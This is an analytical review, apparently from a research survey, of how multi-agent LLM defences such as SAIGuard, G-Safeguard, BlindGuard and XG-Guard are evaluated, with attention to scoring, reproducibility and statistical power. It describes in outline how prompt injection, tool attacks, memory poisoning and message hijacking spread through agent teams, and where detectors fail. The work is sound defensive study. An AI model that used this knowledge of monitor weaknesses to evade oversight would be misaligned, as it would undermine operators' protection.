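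To tune all methods equally, the researcher needs to set a limit in advance, for instance 20 settings for each method and the same number of training runs for each setting. All methods would use the same validation conversations, none of which would appear in the final test. In the clean-data class, the validation set must not contain attacks, so the researcher could choose settings by how often they raise false alarms and how well they detect artificial attackers. The simple rules need the same tuning, because an answer-matching rule or an untrained embedding with a well-chosen threshold may outperform a neural network with default settings.

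## Can a defence that replaces messages be compared with one that isolates agents?

Even with equal information and tuning, SAIGuard would differ from G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard in when and how it responds to an attack. Those three cut an agent's links after it has written something suspicious. SAIGuard checks a message before the recipient acts on it, and replaces it if it is suspicious, without disconnecting any agent. A gap between their scores can therefore come from better detection, earlier action, or replacing messages instead of isolating agents.

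### How SAIGuard checks a message

Suppose a message is on its way to agent r. SAIGuard converts each agent's role, memory, tools and past exchanges into a vector hᵢ, and attaches a second vector to it:

xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = hᵢ ‖ mᵢ

The vector mᵢ is the embedding of the incoming message for agent r and all zeros for every other agent, so the starting state shows which agent receives the message.

A graph neural network then passes these vectors along the team's links. Each layer estimates how one round of conversation would change the agents' states, without any agent writing a message. Shi and colleagues use two layers, although their teams exchange messages for three rounds. In a one-way chain, the influence of a message to agent 1 can therefore reach only agents 2 and 3 in the simulation, but can also reach agent 4 in the real conversation. Their printed formula computes an agent's new state from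 its neighbours' states alone, which would erase the message from the recipient's state after one layer. The code presumably includes the agent's own state as well.

SAIGuard next pools the agents' final states into one vector g for the whole team. A decoder trained on clean conversations tries to rebuild the agents' states, and pooling the rebuilt states gives a rebuilt team vector. The errors are

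eᵢ = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖² for each agent, and e_g = ‖ĝ − g‖² for the team,

where a hat marks a rebuilt version. A message that disturbs the team in an unfamiliar way should be hard to rebuild. SAIGuard compares these errors with its median-based thresholds for agents and for the team. If clean agent errors had a median of 0.20 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.05, the agent threshold would be 0.35, and a message that raised any agent's error to 0.50 would set off an alarm.

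SAIGuard's next step depends on where the message came from. If it came from outside and targets one agent, as a malicious prompt does, SAIGuard replaces it with a benign prompt. If an attacker altered a message between two uncompromised agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. Asking for a rewrite works only if the sender is uncompromised, because an agent compromised by a prompt that the first check missed would probably repeat its argument for the wrong answer.

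The team-level error comes from a pilot study with six agents. After a tool attack on one of them, no single agent's state changed by more than 3.00%, but the combined state changed by 51.78%. Shi and colleagues conclude that a defence must monitor the whole team, because an attack can build up while each agent still looks nearly normal. However, a plain average of six vectors could not change that much unless the vectors almost cancelled one another. The result therefore depends on how Shi and colleagues combined the states, which the paper doesn't explain.

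The team-level alarm may also do less than intended. SAIGuard checks the messages to all agents at once, but after an alarm it intervenes only on messages that exceed the agent-level threshold. According to the published pseudocode, an attack that raised only the team's error would trigger the alarm, but its messages would still pass through unchanged. The pilot study was meant to illustrate this kind of attack.

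### Cutting links after an agent has spoken

G-Safeguard cuts only a flagged agent's outgoing links. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as cutting links in both directions, but their formula removes only the outgoing ones. The difference matters when the detector flags an honest agent. An agent that keeps its incoming links can still read its teammates' replies and correct its own answer, while one that loses both has to work alone.

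In these benchmarks, a defence that acts after a reply can still work, because a detector that judges the agents' first answers can cut links before the attack reaches anyone else. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. In a star network of GPT-4o-mini agents under the tool attack, ASR rose from 2.67% to 24.11% in the first round of messages without a defence, but only from 0.89% to 2.67% with G-Safeguard.

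The delay does more damage when the detector misses an attacker at first. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) let attackers act for one round, then compared treating only the attackers with also treating the agents they had misled. After three rounds, ASR was higher by 11% under memory poisoning and 30% under the tool attack when the misled agents were left untreated. The misled agents were now spreading the error themselves, so cutting off the original attackers no longer stopped it.

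### Where SAIGuard leads

The table gives the averages Shi and colleagues report across chain, tree, star and random topologies. Each cell shows ACC, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.58 / 19.26 | 87.30 / 9.38 | 85.99 / 12.50 | 86.95 / 9.06 | 87.95 / 8.49 |
| Tool attack | 40.15 / 54.06 | 66.91 / 18.09 | 55.00 / 28.10 | 68.15 / 17.51 | 88.16 / 9.62 |
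| Memory poisoning | 52.73 / 51.16 | 77.77 / 39.65 | 75.15 / 39.77 | 78.44 / 38.99 | 94.26 / 3.36 |
| Communication hijacking | 77.65 / 13.99 | 86.11 / 2.32 | 88.14 / 0.78 | 86.99 / 0.46 | 88.96 / 0.00 |
| Average | 63.78 / 34.62 | 79.52 / 17.36 | 76.07 / 20.29 | 80.13 / 16.51 | 89.83 / 5.37 |

SAIGuard has the best average on both measures. Its ACC is 9.70 points higher than XG-Guard's, and its ASR is 11.14 points lower. Memory poisoning accounts for four fifths of the ASR difference. Without that row, the average ASR would be 6.04% for SAIGuard and 9.01% for XG-Guard.

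SAIGuard had the lowest ASR in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and topology. Both exceptions were under prompt injection, where G-Safeguard had a lower ASR on the star and on the random graph (7.54% against 8.93%), and a higher ACC on both. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that SAIGuard doesn't win every prompt-injection test, but argue that it offers a better balance across different attacks.

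Communication hijacking gives some evidence on how much isolation disrupts teamwork. All eight agents are honest in this test, so isolating the sender of an altered message silences an honest agent. Of the defences that isolate agents, BlindGuard's average ACC is only 0.82 points lower than that of SAIGuard, which asks for a new message instead, and XG-Guard reached 90.00% on the tree against SAIGuard's 87.59%. This suggests that isolation did not badly disrupt teamwork here, but the task is MMLU, which needs as little teamwork as CSQA.

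We can't tell from these results how much of SAIGuard's lead comes from its detector, because no row in the table pairs SAIGuard's detector with link cutting or XG-Guard's detector with clean prompts. An operator who already runs XG-Guard might get most of the benefit by switching from link cutting to clean prompts, or almost none of it.

### How the score treats a silenced agent

The rule that at least half of a team's agents must be right can favour one remedy over the other even when detection is perfect. Suppose three agents in a team of eight are attackers, the defence finds all three before they mislead anyone, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

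If the isolated attackers still count as wrong, at least four of the five honest agents must be right. The probability is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 74%.

If the scoring program drops the isolated attackers, only five agents remain, so three correct answers are enough and the probability rises to 94%. If the defence gives the attackers clean prompts, all eight agents are honest, and the chance that at least four are right is 99%. The table also shows the results for weaker and stronger agents.

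| Treatment of the three attackers | Correct answers needed | Agents 60% accurate | Agents 80% accurate | Agents 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, still counted as wrong | 4 of 5 | 34% | 74% | 92% |
| Isolated, dropped from the count | 3 of 5 | 68% | 94% | 99% |
| Given clean prompts | 4 of 8 | 83% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With agents that are 80% accurate, the same perfect detector therefore scores 74% or 99%, depending on the remedy and how votes are counted. About 20 of those 25 points come from counting silenced attackers as wrong. The other five come from the three extra honest votes, which are a real benefit of restoring agents.

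Real agents are not independent. Agents that share a backbone and a prompt probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true effect should be smaller than in the example. If the honest agents all answered the same 80% of questions correctly and missed the rest, every row in the 80% column would be 80%.

The formula in the SAIGuard paper adds up the correct answers of all N agents and compares the total with N/2. Read literally, it still counts isolated attackers, which corresponds to the 74% in the example. But Shi and colleagues also describe isolation as removing an agent from the graph, and code based on that description might reduce N to five. They link to an anonymous release of their code, which should show which count they used.

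ASR may have a similar problem under memory poisoning. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard detect attackers in different ways, yet their average ASRs all lie between 38.99% and 39.77%. If ASR is the share of agents that give the attacker's answer, and isolated attackers still count, even a perfect isolation defence would usually end near 37.5%, the attackers' share of the team. XG-Guard's ASR on the random graph is exactly 37.5%.

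The paper's formula defines ASR as a share of tasks, but most of the reported memory results are multiples of 1/320, as they would be if eight agents each answered 40 questions. XG-Guard's ACC and ASR under memory poisoning also add up to more than 117%. If both were shares of the same tasks, then in at least 17% of all tasks the attack would have succeeded and the team would still have answered correctly.

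This reading is an inference, and checking the code should settle it too. If it is right, isolation protected the honest agents almost completely, and SAIGuard's large lead under memory poisoning comes mostly from turning the attackers back into ordinary agents. But for the tool attack, Shi and colleagues state that they count only attacks on agents that weren't attackers themselves, so SAIGuard's 7.89-point lead over XG-Guard there is better evidence that SAIGuard protects the rest of the team.

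### The case for acting early

Shi and colleagues would object to removing differences in when defences act for the sake of a fair test, because the purpose of their method is to prevent harm before it happens. If an agent sends private data to an outsider through a tool, isolating the agent afterwards can't bring the data back. They add that isolation interrupts useful exchanges, especially when the flagged agent is at the centre of the team. A test that made SAIGuard wait until every agent had spoken would disable its early intervention, which might be the feature an operator wants most.

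This is a good argument for comparing whole defences, which an operator choosing between finished products needs to do. Wang and colleagues also name preventing the first breach as an important aim for future work. But ACC and ASR after several rounds of conversation barely test the claim about irreversible harm, because a wrong answer to an exam question does no lasting damage if the agent corrects it in the next round. A better measure would be the number of harmful tool calls that an agent completes before the defence intervenes.

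Acting early also adds delay, because the recipient must wait for every check. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a language model reads each message, which took an average of 5.60 seconds with Qwen3 and 9.47 seconds with Gemma 4. On that hardware, this is fast enough for monitoring in the background but too slow for holding back live messages. At those speeds, checking eight replies in each of three rounds, one after another, would take between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes, while an entire undefended run in the BlindGuard tests took about half a minute. SAIGuard should be much faster because its check doesn't generate any text.

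Replacing content can also destroy information. *AgentSys* (2026) tests a version that cleans every tool result, suspicious or not, on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. This version was effective against attacks but could remove details that the agent needed for its task. Replacing a malicious prompt with a benign one avoids this problem only if the operator has a benign prompt to use. The benchmark always provides one, but in practice the malicious instruction may be a single sentence in a long document that the agent has to read.

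### Published tests that change one part at a time

INFA-GUARD, a recent defence by Zhou and colleagues, shows that a defence can use replacement without acting early. It needs to observe at least one round of conversation first. It then leaves links intact, replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to clean the replies of agents that the attackers have misled.

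Copying an agent keeps the communication graph intact, but it also multiplies that agent's vote. In the earlier example with agents that are 80% accurate, if the three copies always gave the same answer as the original, the team would be right 88% of the time, compared with 99% for three independent replacements. In a team with specialised roles, copying might also add a second programmer when the team needed a critic.

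When Zhou and colleagues removed the components of INFA-GUARD one at a time, removing this remedy did the most damage. They attribute the difference to the advantage of keeping the graph intact over cutting links.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acts later still, after three rounds. It traces how the error spread, repairs the agents where the error started and reruns the parts of the conversation that depended on them. A repair may involve cleaning an agent's memory or rerunning a tool. The rerun can correct a wrong answer, but it can't undo a data leak.

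Their ablations come closest to separating the effect of detection from that of the remedy. In one, they kept the detector but replaced the repair with direct link cutting. In others, they kept the repair but replaced the learned search for affected agents with a simpler one. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which most agents answered correctly or, under the tool attack, resisted it. All results are for the random topology.

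| Version | Prompt injection, CSQA | Tool attack | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PropGuard | 83.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Link cutting instead of repair | 76.7 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| Greedy search instead of learned search | 76.7 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Random search instead of learned search | 63.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| No defence | 55.0 | 51.7 | 53.3 |

Link cutting lowered task success by 6.6 to 10.0 points, so the choice of remedy seems to matter. The greedy search, which picks suspicious agents by their risk scores, lowered it by at least as much, and the random search lowered it by far more. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, in which case each drop from link cutting is only four to six tasks. Yan and colleagues don't say whether isolated agents still count toward the majority, so the scoring rule may explain part of the drop.

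The missing combination is greedy search with link cutting. Without it, we can't tell whether repair helps a weak detector as much as a strong one. Repair might help a weak detector more, because mistakenly repairing an honest agent can do less harm than isolating it. It might also help less, because no remedy works on an attacker the detector misses.

### A crossed design

A crossed design would test every detector with every remedy on the same saved teams. This is technically possible with existing methods. Wang and colleagues point out that an operator could replace G-Safeguard's link cutting with a filter that cleans a flagged agent's replies. The design should also include a perfect detector, which receives the list of attacked agents, to show the best result each remedy can achieve.

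The ACC figures in the following table are invented, to show how to read such a test.

| Detector | Cut links | Replace prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 62 | 70 |
| XG-Guard | 80 | 87 |
| SAIGuard | 82 | 90 |
| Perfect detector | 84 | 92 |

If the defences were compared as published, SAIGuard with new prompts would beat XG-Guard with link cutting by 10 points. In the table, switching only the detector to SAIGuard's adds just two or three points, while switching only the remedy from link cutting to new prompts adds seven or eight. The last row shows that a better detector could raise XG-Guard's score by at most four points as long as it cuts links. With real data, the pattern could just as easily be the reverse.

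Another useful baseline would flag all eight agents. This ends the conversation if the defence cuts the links of flagged agents. If the defence gives them a standard prompt instead, it removes every attacker's instructions without detecting anything, and in the usual benchmark the honest agents lose nothing because they already share that prompt. A low ASR after replacing prompts is therefore weak evidence of good detection unless the replacement also harms honest agents. It would do so if each agent had its own role and private information, since a standard prompt would then erase something the team needs.

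Another difference is that SAIGuard flags messages while its rivals flag agents, so the experimenter needs fixed rules for converting one kind of flag into the other. One option is to treat a flagged prompt as a flag on the agent that receives it, and a flagged agent as a flag on everything it sends. Hijacked messages need a separate rule because the sender is not compromised. The fairest form of isolation in that case would cut only the link that carried the altered message.

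To study timing, the experimenter can hold back all the replies in a round until the detector has scored them. XG-Guard could then block a bad reply before other agents read it, as SAIGuard can. A second run would deliver the replies first and apply the remedy afterwards. Only detectors that read prompts, memories or tool results can act earlier, before the attacked agent writes anything. SAIGuard should therefore have one run with its normal timing and another in which it waits, to measure how much acting early helps while still letting it do so in the normal run.

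Every run should use the same scoring rule. The simplest rule scores only the five agents that the experimenter didn't attack. In the worked example, perfect isolation and perfect replacement would then both score 94%. This score leaves out the benefit of restored agents' extra votes, so the experimenter should separately report the accuracy of the team's final answer and state whether isolated agents may vote.

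## Do published results agree, and are the differences larger than chance?

The same defence can score very differently in two papers, even when the attack, topology and backbone have the same names. Memory poisoning in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents is a good test case because the G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard papers all report results for it using false passages from PoisonRAG. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds, in per cent.

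| Tests by | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 18.13 | 9.95 | – |
| Miao and colleagues | 22.33 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Pan and colleagues | 20.33 | 4.00 | 14.67 |
| Shi and colleagues | 40.25 | 35.21 | 38.44 |

Published results for the same defence differ widely between papers. BlindGuard removed 55% of the attack's success in its own paper, 28% in the XG-Guard paper and 4.5% in the SAIGuard paper. G-Safeguard removed 45%, 82%, 80% and 12.5% in the four papers. With XG-Guard, the attack success rate on the chain topology was 3.67% in its own paper. The average over four topologies was 4.33% in that paper and 38.99% in the SAIGuard paper.

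The papers also disagree about the order of the defences. Two papers compare the general detector PREM with BlindGuard on this chain, and PREM had the lower ASR in both (6.00% against 10.00% in one, 7.00% against 14.67% in the other). In Shi and colleagues' average over four topologies, however, BlindGuard was 7 points better than PREM.

### Which wrong answers count

Pan and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, define ASR as a proportion of agents. Taken literally, that includes the attackers, but the reported results are too low for this. If three attackers in a team of eight kept arguing for their false answer, ASR would stay near 37.5%, yet many of the reported figures are below 5%. The first three papers must therefore count only, or almost only, the five honest agents.

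Shi and colleagues' memory results, by contrast, seem to count all eight agents, despite their definition by task. If so, their figures should follow from the earlier ones by

ASR over eight agents = (5h + 3p) / 8

where h is the ASR among honest agents and p is the share of attackers' answers that count as successful attacks. The table tests this with p = 100%, using averages over the four topologies. The first column comes from Miao and colleagues, except for XG-Guard's figure, which comes from Pan and colleagues.

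| Defence | Honest agents only | Converted to all eight | Printed by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.75 | 51.7 | 51.16 |
| G-Safeguard | 3.92 | 39.9 | 39.65 |
| BlindGuard | 8.42 | 42.8 | 39.77 |
| XG-Guard | 4.33 | 40.2 | 38.99 |

The converted figures are within about 3 points of the printed ones, although the two columns differ widely before conversion. Much of the apparent collapse of the older defences is therefore probably due to differences in how the results were counted.

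The conversion fits the chain less well. It predicts 51.5% without a defence, 40.0% with G-Safeguard and 43.8% with BlindGuard, all 5 to 11 points too high. The attackers can't always have given the false answer, because the rate would then be at least 37.5%, and the published figure for G-Safeguard is 35.21%. This is plausible, since an agent with a poisoned memory is otherwise an ordinary assistant and may reject the poisoned passage or adopt its neighbours' answers.

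If attackers gave the false answer 90% of the time (an illustrative value), ASR among honest agents on the chain would be 10.4% without a defence, 7.5% with BlindGuard and 2.3% with G-Safeguard. BlindGuard would therefore cut ASR among honest agents by 28% and G-Safeguard by 78%, almost the same as in the XG-Guard paper. The attackers' own answers add a large, nearly constant amount to every score, which makes any percentage reduction look small.

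This doesn't fully explain the difference, because even with that assumption, the undefended chain is only about half as vulnerable as in the other papers. With an answer-by-answer record of each run, anyone could calculate ASR both ways.

### Errors from before the attack

G-Safeguard's ASR was 9.95% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 4.00% in its competitors' tests. Most of this gap existed before the agents exchanged any messages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 8.19% of the answers were already wrong at the start of the defended run, and 8.78% at the start of the undefended one.

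Over three rounds, the error rate rose by 9.35 points in the undefended team and by 1.76 points in the defended team. G-Safeguard therefore prevented 81% of the added errors, close to the 82% and 80% in the two later papers. In Miao and colleagues' version, the defended chain had an ASR of only 3.0% after the first round, so honest agents evidently made few errors of their own. The two groups probably used different questions or different versions of GPT-4o-mini. Reporting the starting error rate, as Wang and colleagues do, reveals such differences.

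For this setting, the main results table in the February 2025 preprint of G-Safeguard gives the drop from 18.13% to 9.95% as 33.58 points, but the correct figure is 8.18 points. The neighbouring cell, for the tool attack, also shows 33.58, which is correct there.

The slip also affected a headline claim in Wang and colleagues' introduction, that G-Safeguard lowers ASR under memory poisoning by 16.27%. Averaging the 20 printed drops in that column, including the wrong one, gives exactly 16.27. Recalculating the drops from the ASR figures gives an average of 15.0. G-Safeguard still lowers ASR on average, but such averages are worth recalculating before reuse.

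### Reruns by overlapping groups

Pan and colleagues repeated all 24 combinations of attack, task and topology from the BlindGuard paper, so the two tables can be compared cell by cell. The undefended teams are a useful control because text encoders, training and tuning can't affect them. Their ASR differed between the papers by 3.1 points on average and 7.4 at most. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A gap of 3 points between two papers is therefore ordinary even without a defence.

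Retraining BlindGuard changed its detection little. Its AUC was lower in 18 of the 24 cells of the rerun and higher in five, but the average loss was only 1.2 points. On the PoisonRAG chain, AUC fell from 81.78% to 80.89%. ASR rose more, from 10.00% to 14.67%, although BlindGuard probably caught nearly the same share of attackers. The agents may have been easier to persuade in that run, or the difference may be chance.

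Memory poisoning on CSQA is another matter. The table gives average ASR over the four topologies, in per cent.

| Defence | Miao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| DOMINANT | 25.3 | 44.9 |
| PREM | 16.6 | 41.6 |
| TAM | 18.0 | 40.0 |
| BlindGuard | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| G-Safeguard | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The results for undefended teams and G-Safeguard hardly changed, but all three general detectors went from neutral or helpful to clearly harmful. Worse detection can't explain all three changes, because TAM's average AUC rose slightly, from 54.8% to 55.8%, while its ASR more than doubled. The difference also doesn't come from Pan and colleagues adding the attackers' answers to the count, because the figures in these rows still fit a count of five honest agents per team.

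Something else must have changed in the runs with these detectors, and the published results don't show what. Until someone finds the cause, XG-Guard's large lead over the general detectors in this test deserves little weight. Its lead over BlindGuard is more reliable, though BlindGuard's ASR also rose by 6 points.

G-Safeguard did better on the PoisonRAG chain in the BlindGuard and XG-Guard papers than in its own, which is evidence against the idea that authors run their competitors' methods carelessly. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain BlindGuard's weak results in the SAIGuard paper either, because four of that paper's seven authors also wrote BlindGuard, including BlindGuard's two joint first authors, Rui Miao and Yixin Liu.

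The overlap makes agreement between the papers weaker evidence, since the groups may have shared code and questions. A rerun by outsiders with new questions would be a better test, and it is most needed for the published results on memory poisoning.

### Recovering the number of questions

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, a reader needs to know how many answers it is based on. Miao and colleagues don't state this number in their description of the experiments, but their percentages give some indication of it.

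Most of their ASR values are whole multiples of 1/300. For example, 23.67% is 71/300, 27.33% is 82/300 and 42.33% is 127/300. Sixty questions with five honest agents each would produce this pattern, and the accuracies without an attack also fit 60 questions. If all eight agents were counted, the values would be multiples of 1/480, but 42.33% is not.

The GSM8K figures mostly fit a total of 295 answers, as they would if one question had been dropped, but no single total fits the tool attack figures. Pan and colleagues' attack success rates mostly fit a total of 300. Wang and colleagues' figures for the PoisonRAG chain fit about 171 answers, so the fall from 18.13% to 9.95% would be from 31 wrong answers to 17. All these totals are inferred from rounded figures.

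The AUC values in the BlindGuard paper are nearly all multiples of 1/225, which suggests that they may not measure a full ranking. Suppose a detector flags three agents in every team of eight, and the program calculates AUC from those yes-or-no flags alone. Let r be the recall, the share of attackers that the detector flags. Each team has three attackers and five honest agents, so every missed attacker means one honest agent flagged by mistake, and the false-alarm rate is 3(1 − r)/5. AUC for a yes-or-no test is the average of the recall and the share of honest agents left alone:

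AUC = ½ [ r + 1 − 0.6(1 − r) ] = 0.2 + 0.8r

Sixty teams contain 180 attackers, so each additional attacker caught raises AUC by 0.8/180, or 1/225. On this reading, BlindGuard's AUC of 80.00% on the CSQA chain under prompt injection means it caught 135 of the 180 attackers (75%). TAM's AUC of 55.11% means it caught 79 (44%). DOMINANT's AUC of 47.11% means it caught 61 (34%), which is less than the 37.5% expected from random flags.

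A true ranking AUC averaged over 15 teams would also move in steps of 1/225, because each team has 3 × 5 = 15 attacked-normal pairs. The first reading seems more likely, because Miao and colleagues say in an appendix that fixing the budget at three keeps the calculation of AUC consistent, and a true ranking AUC needs no budget. Checking BlindGuard's released code should settle which reading is correct.

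The number of teams affects how precise the results are. If there were 60 teams and the detector's hits are independent, the standard error of BlindGuard's 80.00% is about 2.6 points. If there were only 15, it is about twice that. BlindGuard's 25-point lead over TAM is convincing either way. Its 12-point lead over the untrained embeddings (67.56%) is about three standard errors with 60 teams, but only about one and a half with 15.

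### Standard errors for the published gaps

The standard error of a gap estimates how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with new questions. For two methods with ASRs p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent answers, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Under prompt injection on the CSQA chain, BlindGuard's ASR was 23.67% and TAM's was 27.33%. With n = 300, the gap of 3.66 points has a standard error of about 3.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 10.6 points, so these data are compatible with TAM being slightly better.

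The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 300 answers aren't independent. Five agents that use the same model answer the same question and read one another's replies, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For five agents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 300 answers contain as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error of the gap rises from 3.6 to 6.2 points. The 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has published the real correlation.

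The next table applies both calculations to several gaps on the chain. All figures are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Gap in ASR | SE, independent answers | SE, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard and no defence, prompt injection | 18.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| BlindGuard and TAM, prompt injection | 3.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| BlindGuard and untrained embeddings, prompt injection | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
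| XG-Guard and BlindGuard, prompt injection | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| XG-Guard and BlindGuard, memory poisoning | 9.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| XG-Guard and G-Safeguard, memory poisoning | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

All six tests used CSQA. The first three rows come from the BlindGuard paper and the others from the XG-Guard paper. BlindGuard's benefit over no defence is almost three standard errors even with correlated answers, and XG-Guard's advantage over BlindGuard under memory poisoning is more than two and a half standard errors. The other four gaps could easily be due to chance. One of them is XG-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard, which seemed to show an unsupervised method beating the "upper bound". There were eight wrong answers with XG-Guard and 17 with G-Safeguard.

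The first two papers to test BlindGuard on the PoisonRAG chain disagree on how much of the attack's success it removed (55% in one and 28% in the other), but chance alone could explain the difference. Their ASRs of 10.00% and 14.67% correspond to 30 and 44 wrong answers. That gap is 1.7 standard errors if the answers are independent and about one if their correlation is 0.5.

The undefended teams provide a rough check on these calculations. If each paper had drawn 300 independent answers per cell, the two sets of undefended results should differ by about 2.9 points on average, and they differed by 3.1. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected difference would be about 5 points. The smaller observed difference could mean that the answers are nearly independent. But if both groups used the same 60 questions, an unusually hard set would raise ASR in both papers, and the difference between them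 would not reflect that part of the uncertainty.

Small gaps are more convincing when they recur. BlindGuard had a lower ASR than TAM in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack, task and topology in its own paper. The four topologies may share questions, so it is safer to average over them and treat the six combinations of attack and task as separate results. BlindGuard's mean lead over TAM is then 8.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. Its mean lead over PREM is 4.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.7.

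BlindGuard's mean lead over DOMINANT is larger, at 5.9 points, but its interval runs from −0.8 to 12.5. About half of that lead comes from memory poisoning on CSQA, where BlindGuard was 17 points better. The two were almost level under the tool attack. Six results are too few for precise intervals, and they cover only the benchmark's kinds of attack. Still, together they are much stronger evidence that BlindGuard generally beats TAM than any single result is.

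Chance differences are also a reason to be careful with tables that print the best result in each column in bold. If two equally good defences had a true ASR of 25%, and each were tested on 300 independent answers, their measured ASRs would still differ by 2.8 points on average. With seven equally good methods in a column, one will usually appear to lead by chance.

### Larger samples and paired answers

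Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose one defence truly lowers ASR 4 points more than another, and both ASRs are near 25%. With 300 independent answers per method, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect this difference only about 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 10%.

To achieve 80% power, the number of answers for each method must be about

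n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.04² ≈ 1,840

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. At five answers per question, 1,840 independent answers require 368 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 1,100 questions. With the 60 questions that the BlindGuard paper apparently used, the test can reliably detect a gap of about 10 points if the answers are independent, or 17 points if they are correlated.

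Pairing can lower these standard errors considerably, because the effect of a question that is hard for both defences cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. There were 71 errors in 300 answers under BlindGuard and 82 in 300 under TAM. If 60 of the errors under each defence were made by the same agent on the same question, the comparison would depend only on the other 11 errors under BlindGuard and 22 under TAM. The gap would still be 3.7 points, but its standard error would fall from 3.6 to 1.9 if the answers were otherwise independent.

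The published totals don't show how many errors the two defences shared. If they shared about 19, as expected by chance, pairing the answers would not make the comparison more precise. If all 71 of BlindGuard's errors were among TAM's 82, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points and the gap would clearly be larger than chance. Miao and colleagues may have stronger evidence than their table shows, and publishing the result for each agent and question would make clear whether they do.

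The simplest method that handles both pairing and correlated answers works with one number per question:

dᵩ = ASR with defence A on question q − ASR with defence B on question q

The estimated gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Because each question contributes only one number, it doesn't matter how strongly its five agents influence one another.

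If the two defences' ASRs on the same question have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the difference falls to 30% of its unpaired value, which cuts the number of questions needed from 1,100 to about 330. At roughly 0.56 minutes per question, the time Miao and colleagues measured with BlindGuard running, testing two defences against one attack on one topology would take about six hours instead of 21.

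Running each question several times reduces the variation from individual runs but not the variation from the choice of questions. Suppose the true difference between two defences has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, and a single run adds random variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a 4-point gap then takes about 306 questions with one run each, or 159 questions with four runs each. The second option needs fewer questions but more than twice as many runs, so adding new questions is better than repeating old ones if new ones are available.

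### Intervals and equivalence tests

*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of uncertainty more fully, although its defence has a different purpose. The defence hides a team's topology from outsiders by adding fake links and messages. It is useful only if the team's normal behaviour stays almost unchanged, so the evaluation had to show that any difference was small. Failing to detect a difference isn't enough to show this, because a test with a small sample will often miss a large difference.

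They therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes the difference is too large unless the data rule that out. They ran each of 100 test tasks several times with and without the fake links and converted the final outputs into vectors. For each task, they then compared how similar the ordinary outputs were to one another with how similar they were to the outputs produced with the fake links.

For each task, Cheung and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Small samples make this number too high even if nothing has changed, so they shuffled the labels of the outputs, recalculated the divergence and subtracted the average shuffled value from the original result.

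They had set the largest acceptable average difference in advance, at 0.05. To estimate the uncertainty, they used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of tasks from the original 100. They kept all runs of a task together so that repeated runs didn't count as independent tasks. They declared the two versions equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval was between −0.05 and 0.05.

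All 18 combinations of model, topology and dataset passed. In a chain of Llama 3.1 8B agents answering MMLU questions, for example, the difference was 0.0210, with an interval from 0.0094 to 0.0336. This interval and three others exclude zero, so the fake links probably did change the outputs slightly, but the change was smaller than the limit. Readers can see both facts from the intervals, but not from a score alone or the word "significant".

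Cheung and colleagues also used 30 separate development tasks to choose the fake links and kept the 100 test tasks for the final check. They planned a one-sided version of the test to establish that task accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

The same standard makes it less certain that BlindGuard barely affects accuracy when nobody is attacking. If the unchanged accuracy in the memory setting means no losses in 60 questions, the true loss rate could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, just within a 5-point limit. In the prompt-injection setting on the random graph, the team apparently got one fewer question right with BlindGuard. Even if that was the only answer that changed, the true loss rate could be as high as 7.7%, so the test can't rule out a drop of more than 5 points.

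Claims that two defences are "comparable" also need an equivalence test. Pan and colleagues describe XG-Guard as comparable to G-Safeguard on PoisonRAG, where their ASRs on the chain were 3.67% and 4.00%. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.8 to 4.1 points. This is within a limit of 5 points, but that limit is too generous when both ASRs are around 4%, since one defence could let through twice as many errors as the other and still pass. A limit of 2 points would be more informative, but an unpaired test would need roughly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of meeting it if the two defences were equal.

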